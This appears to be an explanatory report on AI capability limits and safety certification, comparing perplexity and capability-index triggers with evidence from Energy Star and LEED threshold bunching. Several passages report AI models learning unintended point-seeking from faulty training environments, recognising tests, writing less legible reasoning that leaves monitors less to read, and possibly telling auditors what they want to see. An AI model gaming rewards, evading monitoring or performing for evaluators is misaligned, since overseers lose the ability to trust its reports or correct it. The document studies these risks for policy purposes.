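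OpenAI's leaders adopted the idea eight days later. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

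### Kaplan's first objection: loss misses reinforcement learning

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. The first is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it cannot measure what a model gains from that training.

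To show this, Kaplan needed a measure of finished models, and used a capability index. Ho and colleagues describe how such an index works. They assume that each model has a single level of capability, *C*, and each benchmark a level of difficulty, *D*. A model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as *C* overtakes *D*. A common formula for the curve is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where *a* controls how steep it is. With *a* = 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. One that is 2 units above it scores 88%, and one that is 4 units above it scores 98%. The benchmark can hardly distinguish between still better models, but a harder one can. By fitting the curves to about 40 benchmarks at once, Ho and colleagues placed some 200 models on one scale, even though many of the models had not taken the same tests.

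The research group Epoch AI publishes an index based on this method. Anthropic has its own version with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes about the group. 机器之心 reports these figures from Kaplan's article.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
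| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's test losses are not comparable, because each company used its own data and units. The index scores are not quite comparable either, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones. Comparisons within a company are sounder. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their index scores differ by up to 22 points. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The three Claude Sonnet models' scores rose by more than 10 points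 with no visible change in loss.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss can set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper one. A low loss is therefore a good reason to examine a model, but a high loss doesn't justify skipping the examination. This is a serious weakness in using loss to trigger examinations, because the worst failure of a trigger is to miss a dangerous model.

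Loss and capability also diverge over longer periods. thezvi observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on the public capability index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Someone who tracked only loss would have missed this acceleration. Part of the flat stretch in loss may be an artefact, however, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for that.

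Anthropic's figures for 2026 fit Pachocki's view better. 机器之心 reports both loss and index for seven Claude models from that year, three of them unreleased. Ranking the models by loss gives the same order as ranking them by index, except for one pair. An unreleased August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points less on the index. Seven models from one company is a small sample, and both measures improved with time, so the agreement does not prove that lower loss caused the higher scores. But it suggests that loss can be informative when pretraining is improving quickly.

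Even then, the relationship between loss and the capability index is unstable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without a matching acceleration in the index. Kaplan's side can take this as evidence that loss is a poor guide to capability. Pachocki could answer that the newer models have abilities that the index's benchmarks don't test, which was the original reason for watching loss. The two sides can't settle this with the data because each doubts the other's measure.

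Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much a limit might achieve, using reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equally good base models, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the figure held for the leading companies, a year's progress would take about two years under a fixed limit, or between 1.3 and 2.9 years allowing for the uncertainty. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold. Companies would also put more effort into everything the limit did not cover, so Ivanov treats halving the rate of progress as the most a limit could do.

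### A number that is cheap to make worse

Kaplan's second objection is that developers facing a limit on loss would have an incentive to game it by making their base models look worse than they are. Energy Star applicants have the opposite incentive, to make a refrigerator look more efficient.

The perplexity formula makes it easy to make a capable model look weak. If a model gives zero probability to a token that then appears, the loss on that token, −ln 0, is infinite, and so is the perplexity of the whole text. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter, so it would escape any capability limit based on perplexity. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but Kaplan lists subtler ones. A developer could change how it reduces the learning rate (the size of the model's adjustments)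 at the end of pretraining, add a second training goal, or test on text whose format differs slightly from the training data. Each can raise the measured loss without weakening the model that emerges from reinforcement learning.

Some of these changes might also have honest purposes. Larsen and colleagues ask how an auditor should judge a company that starts training its models to predict several tokens at once. The company may have found a better method, but its loss on single tokens could no longer be interpreted the same way. They think auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain a model briefly to see whether the developer had hidden some of the model's ability.

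A company would have more to lose by cheating on a capability index than on pretraining loss. Customers pay for models that can write code and solve problems, not for low pretraining loss. A company therefore gives up almost nothing by making its pretraining loss worse, but to lower its index score it would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results, and Kaplan thinks auditors would catch misreporting more easily. This is a good argument for basing triggers on properties that customers value, but it is weaker for models that a company keeps for its own research, since no customer will notice if they do badly in a test.

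### Where a limit would push developers

If a limit applied only to pretraining, companies could take a smaller base model and put far more effort into reinforcement learning. They could even include some ordinary text prediction in the reinforcement-learning stage, where it would not count toward the limit. Kaplan's third objection is that this shift might be more dangerous than the progress it replaced.

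Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, each with tasks and a way of scoring them. A scoring mistake can teach a model to seek points in ways nobody intended, and intensive training strengthens the habit. Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技.

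Kaplan also compares four models that went through later training together. In an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67. The models with stronger base models behaved better. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. Four models are too few to show much, and none of them is the case Kaplan fears, a small base model after unusually heavy reinforcement learning.

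OpenAI has the opposite concern. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat less legible, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had more control than earlier models over what it wrote in its reasoning. Kaplan accepts both points but expects monitors to improve along with the models they watch. Whether a limit on loss would make AI safer depends largely on which of these dangers grows faster, and neither company has measured that.

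Larsen and colleagues share several of these worries but still support a limit. They think developers could start with incomplete rules and improve them later, and that companies would probably notice flagrant gaming. Their main worry is that researchers would keep discovering better training methods during a pause, and that a company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then apply them all at once. They would therefore also limit research on pretraining methods.

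### What would go beside perplexity

The two companies' positions are closer than reports of a dispute suggest. Pachocki's proposal always included "other measurements", and Pachocki named advances outside pretraining as one of its difficulties. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan also wants independent evaluators inside the companies, with access to unreleased models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes some related measures, including how much AI research AI systems do and how a company divides its computing power.

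Neither company has published a rule for combining the measures. Averaging them would be a poor choice because a high loss could offset a high capability score. It would be safer to trigger a review when a model crosses any one of several thresholds. With thresholds at a loss of 0.88 and an index score of 140, for example, GPT-4.5 would trigger a review because of its loss, o1 and o3 would because of their scores, and GPT-4o would not. Requiring a minimum on every hazard works the same way for certification, since one bad result is enough to withhold the certificate. Each added threshold also catches more harmless models, but those models would only get a closer look.

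### When a safety score mostly reflects capability

Loss, computing power and capability indices all measure how powerful a model is. They can help a regulator choose which models to examine, but they cannot support a safety certificate, because a capable model may be safe or dangerous depending on its training and safeguards. A certifier would have to measure safety more directly, and many tests presented as safety tests also measure capability.

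In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated one capability score for each of dozens of language models from its results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. This score accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in those results. They then checked how closely the models' results on safety benchmarks correlated with this score.

More capable models did better on several safety benchmarks. The correlation with capability was around 0.8 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and on ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. A company could therefore present ordinary progress as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". But results on some tests of bias and of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) had little to do with capability. On a test of knowledge useful for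 making weapons, more capable models were markedly less safe because they knew more.

A buyer can reasonably value a truthful chatbot whatever made it truthful, so the objection is stronger against a company's claims about its safety work than against a certificate that describes how a product behaves. But a threshold on such a benchmark would be a weak incentive, because almost every new model would pass within a year or two, including those whose developers had spent nothing on safety. If the label read "safe" when the benchmark measured only how rarely a model repeats misconceptions, buyers would have no warning that the same models were becoming more helpful to poisoners.

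Later work suggests that better tests can separate honesty from accuracy. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues first asked a model a neutral question to find out what it believed. They then pressured it to say something else, and counted a lie when it contradicted its earlier answer. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. A test that only compared answers with the facts would have wrongly rated them as more honest.

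The same problem arises in Kaplan's comparison of the four Claude models, where audit scores improved with the strength of the base model. That may be because stronger models learn good behaviour more thoroughly, as Kaplan thinks, or because they are better at inferring what an auditor wants to see.

### What evidence would be good enough

The basic requirement for a certificate is that its measure predicts harm outside the test. To check this, researchers could take a few dozen products that weren't used to design the test, record their scores before release, and then count incidents per million conversations. If low-scoring products regularly caused more incidents, that would be some evidence that the score can stand in for safety, at least for the kinds of incident counted.

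They would then have to check that the score adds something to capability. Suppose, in an invented study, the safety score has a correlation of −0.6 with incidents, which looks useful. But capability has a correlation of −0.7 with incidents and 0.8 with the safety score. The standard formula for the correlation that remains when capability is held constant gives

(−0.6 − (−0.7 × 0.8)) / √((1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.8²)) ≈ −0.09

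Almost nothing remains. Among equally capable products, the safety score would hardly help a buyer choose.

A single measure would also have to work across hazards. One score could represent every hazard if products that protected privacy well also resisted weapons misuse, reliably refused to encourage self-harm and so on. In the MLCommons trial, two of the models were high risk on some hazards but not on others, which gives some reason to doubt this. Researchers could test the idea by trying to predict each hazard score from the others. They would have to repeat the test after developers knew which score counted, because developers might then improve that score without improving the rest.

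Evidence for a trigger would be easier to gather. Regulators could check how many of the models that experts later judged to need stronger safeguards a proposed threshold would have flagged, and how many harmless models it would also have flagged. Perplexity alone would do badly if o3 needed stronger safeguards and GPT-4.5 did not. It might do better on 2026 models, and companies could find out fairly quickly by testing their past base models on a shared text.

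For the most serious hazards, certifiers cannot wait for incidents to happen and then count them. To measure how much a model helps people develop biological weapons, they would have to use indirect evidence, such as controlled trials of whether people with the model get further on a harmless but similar laboratory task than people without it.

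## How manufacturers respond to a pass/fail line

Even if a measure predicts harm well, certification will achieve less than hoped if applicants improve their products only enough to pass. The best evidence on whether they do this comes from American refrigerators, because manufacturers must report every model's electricity use, including models without the Energy Star label.

### The arithmetic of a threshold

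In an invented example, buyers pay $30 more for a refrigerator with an efficiency label but nothing extra for efficiency itself. A refrigerator costs $4 more to make for each percentage point its electricity use is below the legal maximum. To earn the label, it must use at least 20% less than that maximum.

A model at 14% needs six more points to reach the 20% line. They cost $24 and raise the price by $30, so the manufacturer gains $6 by adding them. A model at 10% would need $40 of improvements to earn the same $30, so its manufacturer doesn't improve it. No manufacturer gains by going on to 25%, because the extra five points cost $20 and don't raise the price further. Manufacturers therefore bring models that start between 12.5% and 20% up to exactly 20%, and leave those below 12.5% unchanged.

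A stricter threshold would change which models are worth improving. If the label required 25%, a manufacturer would spend $28 to improve the model at 18% but would leave the model at 14% unchanged, because bringing it up to the threshold would now cost $44.

A label can also make some products worse. Suppose a manufacturer sells a model at 25% to people who work out their electricity bills. If enough of them start looking for the label instead, the manufacturer can cut the model back to 20%, save $20 and still charge the extra $30.

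### Two clusters of refrigerators

Houde's *Bunching with the Stars* (2022) found that real manufacturers behaved much like this. It combines Federal Trade Commission records of the full-size refrigerators on the US market with efficiency data from EPA and the California Energy Commission. A large retailer supplied prices and further details of the models.

From 2003 to 2010, most models clustered at one of two levels, just meeting either the legal limit on electricity use or the Energy Star requirement. Few used less electricity than Energy Star required. The requirement was 10% below the legal maximum until January 2004, 15% until April 2008 and 20% after that, and the Energy Star cluster moved each time. This is strong evidence that manufacturers were aiming at the threshold, because they could not have reached 15% so soon if 10% had been the best they could do.

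Manufacturers also responded quickly to new requirements. EPA usually announces a requirement a year ahead, and manufacturers released compliant models in the year of the announcement. Once the requirement took effect, they discontinued the models that had lost the label. Models exceeded the current requirement mainly in the run-up to a stricter one.

Each manufacturer tended to sell refrigerators in both clusters rather than specialise in efficient or cheap ones, so it could charge more to buyers who valued the label without losing the rest. Over time the lower cluster shrank and the upper one grew. Houde thinks the label may have encouraged manufacturers to find cheaper ways of saving electricity, or competition may have pushed them to offer more certified models. Manufacturers may also have held back their best designs to avoid showing EPA that it could require more.

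Manufacturers may take years to respond to a new label. Energy Star began to cover refrigerators in 1997. Charts in Houde's 2013 draft of *Bunching with the Stars* show that the range of efficiency on offer in 1999 was still similar to that in 1995, with most models at the legal limit and some 5% to 20% better. Houde infers that manufacturers did not yet believe buyers valued the label.

Air conditioners formed the same two clusters, but other appliances followed the pattern less closely. Dishwashers gathered more loosely around the threshold, and clothes washers gathered at it in 2005 and 2006 but later tended to exceed it. The requirements for dishwashers and clothes washers cover water as well as energy, and Houde suggests that manufacturers find it harder to hit two linked targets exactly. If so, products certified against several related criteria might exceed them by some margin. But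 the clothes washer requirement may just have been easy to meet, since by late 2012 every clothes washer on sale at the main American retailers qualified.

### A bigger refrigerator gets a bigger allowance

Energy Star's requirement for refrigerators is attribute-based, meaning the amount of electricity a refrigerator may use depends on its size and features. Manufacturers can therefore earn the label by changing those features as well as by reducing electricity use.

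Under the current formula for a top-freezer refrigerator with no icemaker, each extra cubic foot of adjusted volume raises the limit by 7.26 kilowatt-hours a year. Suppose a model with an adjusted volume of 20 cubic feet uses 359 kilowatt-hours a year, three more than its limit of 356. The manufacturer could improve the insulation, or it could add a cubic foot of adjusted volume, which raises the limit to 363. If the bigger model uses 362, it earns the label even though it uses more electricity than the smaller one.

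Houde plotted refrigerators' volume against their electricity use and found that models lined up along the legal and Energy Star limits for each type. Certified models also had more of the features that earn a larger electricity allowance.

| Average or share of models | Never certified | Met the 15% requirement | Met the 20% requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use (kWh a year) | 615 | 538 | 504 |
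| Adjusted volume (cubic feet) | 26.2 | 27.3 | 27.6 |
| Has an icemaker | 40% | 61% | 71% |
| Freezer at the bottom | 20% | 26% | 37% |
| Stainless steel finish | 9% | 16% | 25% |

Certified models used less electricity despite being larger, so manufacturers did not earn the label through size alone. Stainless steel was also more common on certified models, though it affects neither electricity use nor the allowance. Manufacturers seem to have combined the label with luxury features, probably because richer households were more likely to buy certified refrigerators. This may also explain some of the difference in size and icemakers, so the table can't show how often manufacturers enlarged a model to qualify for the label.

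An AI certifier would create a similar choice if it set a looser limit for coding assistants than for companion chatbots. A developer whose companion chatbot narrowly failed could make it safer, or add some coding features and apply for certification as a coding assistant. The certifier could make switching categories harder by basing the category on who actually uses the product.

### What the label was worth

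Houde estimated the price premium for certified refrigerators in three ways. Two compare prices before and after models lost the label, in 2008 because of the stricter requirement and in 2010 because of incorrect tests. The third compares 50 pairs of same-brand models that looked identical to buyers but differed in electricity use and often in certification. The estimates range from about 1% to 6%, or $13 to $78 on a $1,300 refrigerator, so the invented $30 premium is realistic.

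Manufacturers permanently cut recommended prices by about 6% on models that lost the Energy Star label after the 2010 retests. The retailer also cut its prices on these models, but they recovered after about 12 weeks. Losing the label was only part of the reason for the price cuts, because the models also had to show higher electricity use on their EnergyGuide labels.

The matched pairs separate the effect of the label from the effect of lower electricity use. The label added between 0.9 and 2.6 percentage points to the markup. The average difference in electricity use within a pair, 80 kilowatt-hours a year, added only 0.3 to 0.6 points, and in most versions of the analysis that effect was not statistically significant. Sellers therefore earned most of the extra markup for efficiency by reaching the threshold, much as in the invented example.

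Houde also argues that the higher markups exceed what buyers save on electricity, but this looks like an arithmetic slip. The paper puts the lifetime saving at about $100 on a $1,000 refrigerator, or 10% of the price, while the combined difference in markups is 1% to 3%.

### Would refrigerators be more efficient without the label?

Manufacturers tend to stop at the label's threshold, but without the label they might have stopped at the legal minimum for efficiency, so this tendency doesn't show whether the label does more good than harm. Houde's study of refrigerator buyers couldn't show this either, because its simulation kept the manufacturers' products fixed. Houde's *The Incidence of Coarse Certification* (2018) lets manufacturers change both efficiency and prices in response to buyers and to one another, then compares the market with and without Energy Star.

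Without the label, more refrigerators only just meet the legal minimum for efficiency, but a few far exceed the old Energy Star requirement. Those few raise efficiency by more than the others lower it, so refrigerators are more efficient overall. The label had crowded out the most efficient refrigerators because too many buyers were content with a certified one. Consumers are better off without the label, especially rich households in places with expensive electricity, while most manufacturers are slightly worse off.

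Houde finds that the label tends not to raise welfare, the combined benefit to buyers, firms and the environment, unless electricity is cheap or the requirement is very strict. When electricity is cheap, few people would pay for a highly efficient refrigerator anyway, so the label probably crowds out few such models. Under a very strict requirement, a refrigerator that just qualifies is already highly efficient.

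The 2013 draft was much more favourable to the label. Removing the label raised the average electricity use of the refrigerators people bought by 43 kilowatt-hours a year, or about 8%. The label was worth $889 million a year to the US refrigerator market, although $886 million of that was profit and consumers were slightly worse off. Some manufacturers would still have sold efficient models without the label. If all refrigerators had fallen back to the legal limit, electricity use would have risen by 104 kilowatt-hours, so assuming they would do so would have more than doubled the label's estimated saving.

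The most likely reason for the reversal is the estimated cost of efficiency. In the draft's main simulation, making a typical refrigerator 1% more efficient raised its cost by 0.82%. When Houde reduced that figure to about 0.27%, the label increased electricity use, because manufacturers could then afford to make very efficient models but the label discouraged them from doing so. By 2022, Houde used about 0.18% for American and Korean manufacturers and 0.82% for the others. A shift towards lower costs would explain the less favourable result in 2018.

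The 2022 paper also simulates a $50 licence fee on each certified refrigerator. Certified models lose market share, and average electricity use rises by 13 kilowatt-hours a year, which suggests that the label was still saving some electricity. This result does not directly contradict the simulation that removed the label, because the fee leaves the label in place.

Evidence from real sales also suggests that stricter requirements can lead manufacturers to make better products. In *Appliance Efficiency Standards and Price Discrimination* (2013), Spurlock studied clothes washers in 2004 and 2007, when the government tightened both the legal minimum and the Energy Star requirement. Many new models appeared in the most efficient part of the market, and prices fell. In 2004, manufacturers modified many existing washers and reintroduced them, which suggests that they had left cheap improvements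 undone. But both requirements changed on the same dates, so Spurlock's results can't show how much of the improvement was due to the label.

The level of the threshold also matters. In the 2013 draft, manufacturers' profits were highest when the label required pollution only 5% below the legal maximum, but this caused slightly more pollution than having no label. Pollution was lowest when the requirement was 25% below the maximum. A certificate that is too easy to earn can be worse than none, because it satisfies buyers who would otherwise look for something better.

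### More grades, more lines

The EU's graded energy label has several thresholds instead of one. In the invented example, splitting the $30 label into three grades worth $10 each has mixed effects.

| Model starts at | One threshold at 20%, worth $30 | Thresholds at 15%, 20% and 25%, worth $10 each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Stays at 10% | Stays at 10% |
| 14% | Rises to 20% | Rises to 15% |
| 18% | Rises to 20% | Rises to 20% |
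| 23% | Stays at 23% | Rises to 25% |

With grades, the manufacturer improves the model at 23%, which it had no reason to do under a single threshold. But it now adds only one point to the model at 14%, since a $10 reward justifies at most 2.5 points of work. Total improvement falls from eight points to five. If buyers instead paid $2 for every point, with no thresholds, the manufacturer would improve nothing, because each point costs $4. When rewards are small, concentrating them at one threshold can produce more improvement. Grades work better if buyers will pay more in total for a graded label, for instance because some want only the best models.

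Kesselring (2025), in *Energy labels in the European Union*, looked for bunching, an unusual concentration of products at or just above a threshold, among washing machines in the EU and found sales strongly concentrated around the boundaries between grades. Both buyers and manufacturers contributed. Buyers paid attention to the grade but too little to differences within it, so manufacturers had little reason to improve a machine that had already reached its grade.

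But a new group of machines also appeared at the threshold for the highest grade. The top grade gave manufacturers a target that Energy Star's single threshold does not offer. Kesselring found no sign that manufacturers charged more for machines with better grades, and attributes this to competition. A good grade may have increased sales instead, so a certificate can change products even if buyers won't pay more for it.

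Grades stop helping buyers when nearly every product gets a good one. Before March 2021, most refrigerators in the EU were in the top grades, A+ to A+++, so the EU went back to a scale from A to G and left A empty at first. Doganoglu, Grzybowski and Verboven (2025), in *How Effective are Energy Labels?*, simulated the new labels on the refrigerators that were on sale a month before the change. In the simulation, buyers made better choices, which cut average electricity use by 0.7% in France to 2.2% in Germany. The simulation leaves out redesigns by manufacturers, which the empty top grade was partly meant to encourage.

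In simulations by Doganoglu and colleagues, replacing all refrigerators graded F or G with ones graded E cut electricity use by 10% to 16% but raised prices by 6% to 9%. Taxing refrigerators with above-average electricity use and subsidising the rest cut electricity use by 2% to 5% when the payments were set to correct for buyers' neglect of running costs. If such payments vary with each kilowatt-hour, manufacturers have no threshold to stop at. For AI, an insurer could similarly charge a little less for each measured reduction in risk.

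### What carries over to AI

AI developers also respond to rewards, but they pay for much of their safety work only once, while a refrigerator manufacturer pays for better insulation in every unit. The same threshold could therefore be trivial for the largest developers and unaffordable for small ones. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million to develop and a certificate brings in an extra $1 a year per subscriber. A company with 10 million subscribers would earn the cost back in about ten weeks, while one with 50,000 would need 40 years.

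Developers can also easily change a product after release. A stricter requirement can therefore improve a chatbot that millions of people already use, whereas a refrigerator sold in 2007 stayed as it was when the requirement rose. But updates also make it easier to weaken safeguards. Strong safeguards tend to annoy users by blocking some harmless requests. A developer whose chatbot gave harmful answers at a fifth of the permitted rate could loosen its filter until the rate was just within the limit, which would please customers without losing the certificate.

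Hitting a threshold exactly is harder for a chatbot than for a refrigerator. The test of 2,995 prompts described earlier would force developers to do much better than the threshold, because a chatbot that only just met it would usually fail by chance. With the longer test of about 51,000 prompts, a developer could pass comfortably at half the permitted rate. The drawback of a more precise test is that it lets developers aim closer to the limit.

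The most important difference between appliances and AI is how much harm can remain after a product passes. A kilowatt-hour saved is worth about the same wherever it comes from, so a manufacturer that stops at a 20% saving has still delivered a benefit. With AI, most of the harm may come from a few rare failures. Suppose that out of 10 million chatbot answers, 20,000 give bad advice that does $10 of damage each, and one helps a criminal do $10 million of damage. The developer halves the bad advice and earns a certificate, but total damage falls only from $10.2 million to $10.1 million, about 1%. A random test of 3,000 answers would have only a 0.03% chance of including the one that helped the criminal.

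### Do AI developers stop at thresholds?

There appears to be no empirical study of whether AI developers stop improving safety once they reach a threshold. The nearest case is the training-compute threshold in California's and New York's AI laws. If developers were staying just below it, their models should cluster there. But many of Anthropic's 2026 models used far less compute than the threshold, and more efficient training methods explain this at least as well as an effort to avoid the laws.

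Theory predicts that developers would stop at the pass line. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) models a regulator that lets developers release any AI model that reaches a minimum level of compliance, and proves that every participating developer does just enough to reach it. The paper proposes an auction that would make it profitable to do more. The proof assumes idealised companies that care only about the reward, so it shows that the incentive to stop at the minimum exists, but not how strongly real developers respond to it.

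A threshold can even reduce safety when two companies both contribute to a product's safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it, for example into a homework helper. In a simple version, revenue is twice the product's final safety level, the companies split it equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so final safety is 1.0. Each company receives 1.0 in revenue and pays 0.25, for a profit of 0.75.

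Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to have a safety level of at least 0.9. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist must supply all 0.9. That costs 0.81 and brings in 0.9, so the specialist still makes a small profit and stays in business. The developer earns 0.9 without contributing anything, which is more than the 0.75 it earned before the rule. The rule therefore lowers final safety from 1.0 to 0.9.

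Laufer and colleagues find that setting suitable minimums for both companies avoids this problem and can leave both better off. Their minimums are compulsory, so the result applies to a voluntary certificate only if customers effectively demand one. A certifier of homework helpers should still be wary of looking only at the finished product.

Business customers might give developers a reason to exceed a threshold. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a theoretical market in which companies that build on an AI model bear some of the cost of its failures, so they will pay more for access to a safer one. Competition among those companies generally increases investment in safety in that market. These companies resemble the refrigerator buyers who calculate running costs, and a certificate could weaken their influence on developers if they relied on it instead of doing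 their own checks.

The level of the threshold also matters in simulated AI certification. *Delegation Rights* (2026) simulates a certificate for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, and finds that welfare rises and then falls as the standard tightens, because a lenient standard hardly reduces risk and a very strict one costs too much to meet. The best standard in the simulation requires more investment than the rewards justify, so it might need support from subsidies or relief from liability.

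Starting in October 2027, Connecticut's pilot could provide some of the missing evidence, if verifiers publish exact scores as well as pass/fail results. Houde compared thousands of refrigerator models, but the pilot may cover only a few dozen AI models, too few to show convincingly that scores cluster at the pass line. Researchers could instead follow each developer over time. If a developer's scores improve steadily until they meet a verifier's target and then level off, while its scores on hazards without a target keep improving, the target probably caused the leveling off.

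## How applicants respond to a points rating

A rating with many criteria gives applicants more ways to improve than a pass/fail label does, and several grades give them a reason to keep improving. If this stopped applicants from aiming for just enough points to reach a grade, about as many LEED buildings would score just below each threshold as just above it. Researchers can check this because the U.S. Green Building Council publishes buildings' total scores.

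### Where LEED scores pile up

Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini (2014), in *Performance or Marketing Benefits?*, examined the scores of 5,238 new buildings under versions 2.0 to 2.2 of LEED. These versions offered up to 69 points. A building needed 26 to be Certified, 33 for Silver, 39 for Gold and 52 for Platinum.

Matisoff and colleagues estimated how many buildings would have received each score if the levels had not influenced applicants. They did this by fitting a smooth curve to the data, leaving out the scores on either side of each threshold. In the more cautious of their two versions, they left out one score on each side.

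| Level | Buildings one point short | Buildings exactly at the threshold | Estimate from the smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver (33) | 66 | 494 | 209 |
| Gold (39) | 48 | 523 | 205 |
| Platinum (52) | 1 | 65 | 28 |

Across all four levels, 798 more buildings than expected scored exactly at a threshold, and another 215 scored one point above it. Together, these made up about 19% of the sample. When Matisoff and colleagues left out two scores on each side, the excess rose to 27%. They found no jump at 43 points, where no level begins.

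More projects than expected score one point above a threshold because teams apply for a few more credits than they need, in case the council rejects some. The *LEED Cost Study* (2004), which consultants wrote for the General Services Administration, the US government's main landlord, allows two spare points at every level and calls this common practice.

The figures for the lowest level are harder to interpret, because buildings that score below 26 get no certificate and hardly appear in the data. Excluding that level lowers the cautious estimate of the excess to 16%. Non-profits aimed at thresholds too. The excess was about 22% among buildings they owned and 18% among those owned by for-profit firms.

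More recent scores show a similar pattern. Overbey (2021), in *Influence of Minimum Project Requirements on Sustainable Design Outcomes*, looked at about 30,000 new-building projects from the previous four years, when Silver began at 50 points, Gold at 60 and Platinum at 80. The most common scores were 51, 60 and 83. The average score at each level was only three to six points above the minimum, although Gold covers a range of 20 points and Platinum a wider one.

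The exception was the basic Certified level, which began at 40 points but where the most common score was 48. Overbey, an architect, suggests that many of these teams had aimed for Silver and fallen short. Overbey's article appeared in a trade magazine and doesn't compare the scores with a smooth curve, but academic research supports its findings. Pushkar and Verbitsky, in *LEED-NC 2009 Silver to Gold Certified Projects in the US in 2012–2017*, describe two earlier studies, one of more than 2,000 projects and the other of more than 1,000, that found scores clustered slightly above the thresholds.

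### Did the levels make buildings greener?

Matisoff and colleagues argue that the 39th point should improve a building about as much as the 38th, so if far more teams stop at 39 than at 38, the difference must come from the value of calling the building Gold. They conclude that owners care a great deal about marketing, but that marketing also does some good, because a team that expects to score 37 will look for two more points. They estimate that this effect added at least 1,570 to 4,190 points across the sample, or 0.3 to 0.8 points per building, when the average building scored 37.

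Legal requirements and tax breaks may also be reasons, along with marketing. USA Today reported in October 2012 that more than 200 states, cities and federal agencies required LEED certification for new public buildings, and that nearly 200 jurisdictions gave LEED builders tax breaks or other incentives. If a law or tax break depends on a particular level, a team has reason to earn the last point it needs, even if certification wouldn't attract tenants.

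The levels may also have held some buildings back. Every score from 41 to 51 had fewer buildings than the smooth curve predicts. Some teams might have gone on to 43 or 45 points if they had not already secured Gold at 39, just as a refrigerator manufacturer may cut a very efficient model back to the Energy Star requirement. Final scores don't show where each team would otherwise have stopped, so the share of buildings that the levels improved could be well below the excess at the thresholds.

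Applicants still aim for thresholds when a points rating has several levels. The rating probably leads some of them to raise their scores, but usually only enough to reach the next threshold.

### Energy use in 60 federal buildings

Two extra points may not improve the property that the certificate's user cares about most. In 2010, GSA announced a $5.55 billion plan to save energy in federal buildings. It chose LEED and a similar rating called Green Globes over Energy Star, and nearly all the certified buildings were certified under LEED.

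Clay, Severnini and Sun (2021), in *Does LEED Certification Save Energy?*, studied 60 federal buildings that earned LEED certificates after retrofits. They matched each one with five uncertified federal buildings of similar size and earlier energy use. They compared how energy use per square foot changed in the two groups after the LEED buildings registered for certification, adjusting for weather. If energy use fell by 12% in a LEED building and by 9% in its matches, they would attribute a reduction of only about 3% to certification.

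Certification reduced energy use by an estimated 3.0% on average, but the uncertainty ranges from a 12% reduction to a 6% increase. A worthwhile saving is therefore possible, but the study found no clear evidence of one, even though saving energy was an explicit federal goal and energy had the largest weight in the rating.

Buildings that scored one standard deviation higher on the energy criteria (a typical difference between buildings in the sample) used 12.6% less energy after certification. In a building of 400,000 square feet, that would save about $100,000 a year. But buildings that scored one standard deviation higher on the water criteria used 6.3% more energy.

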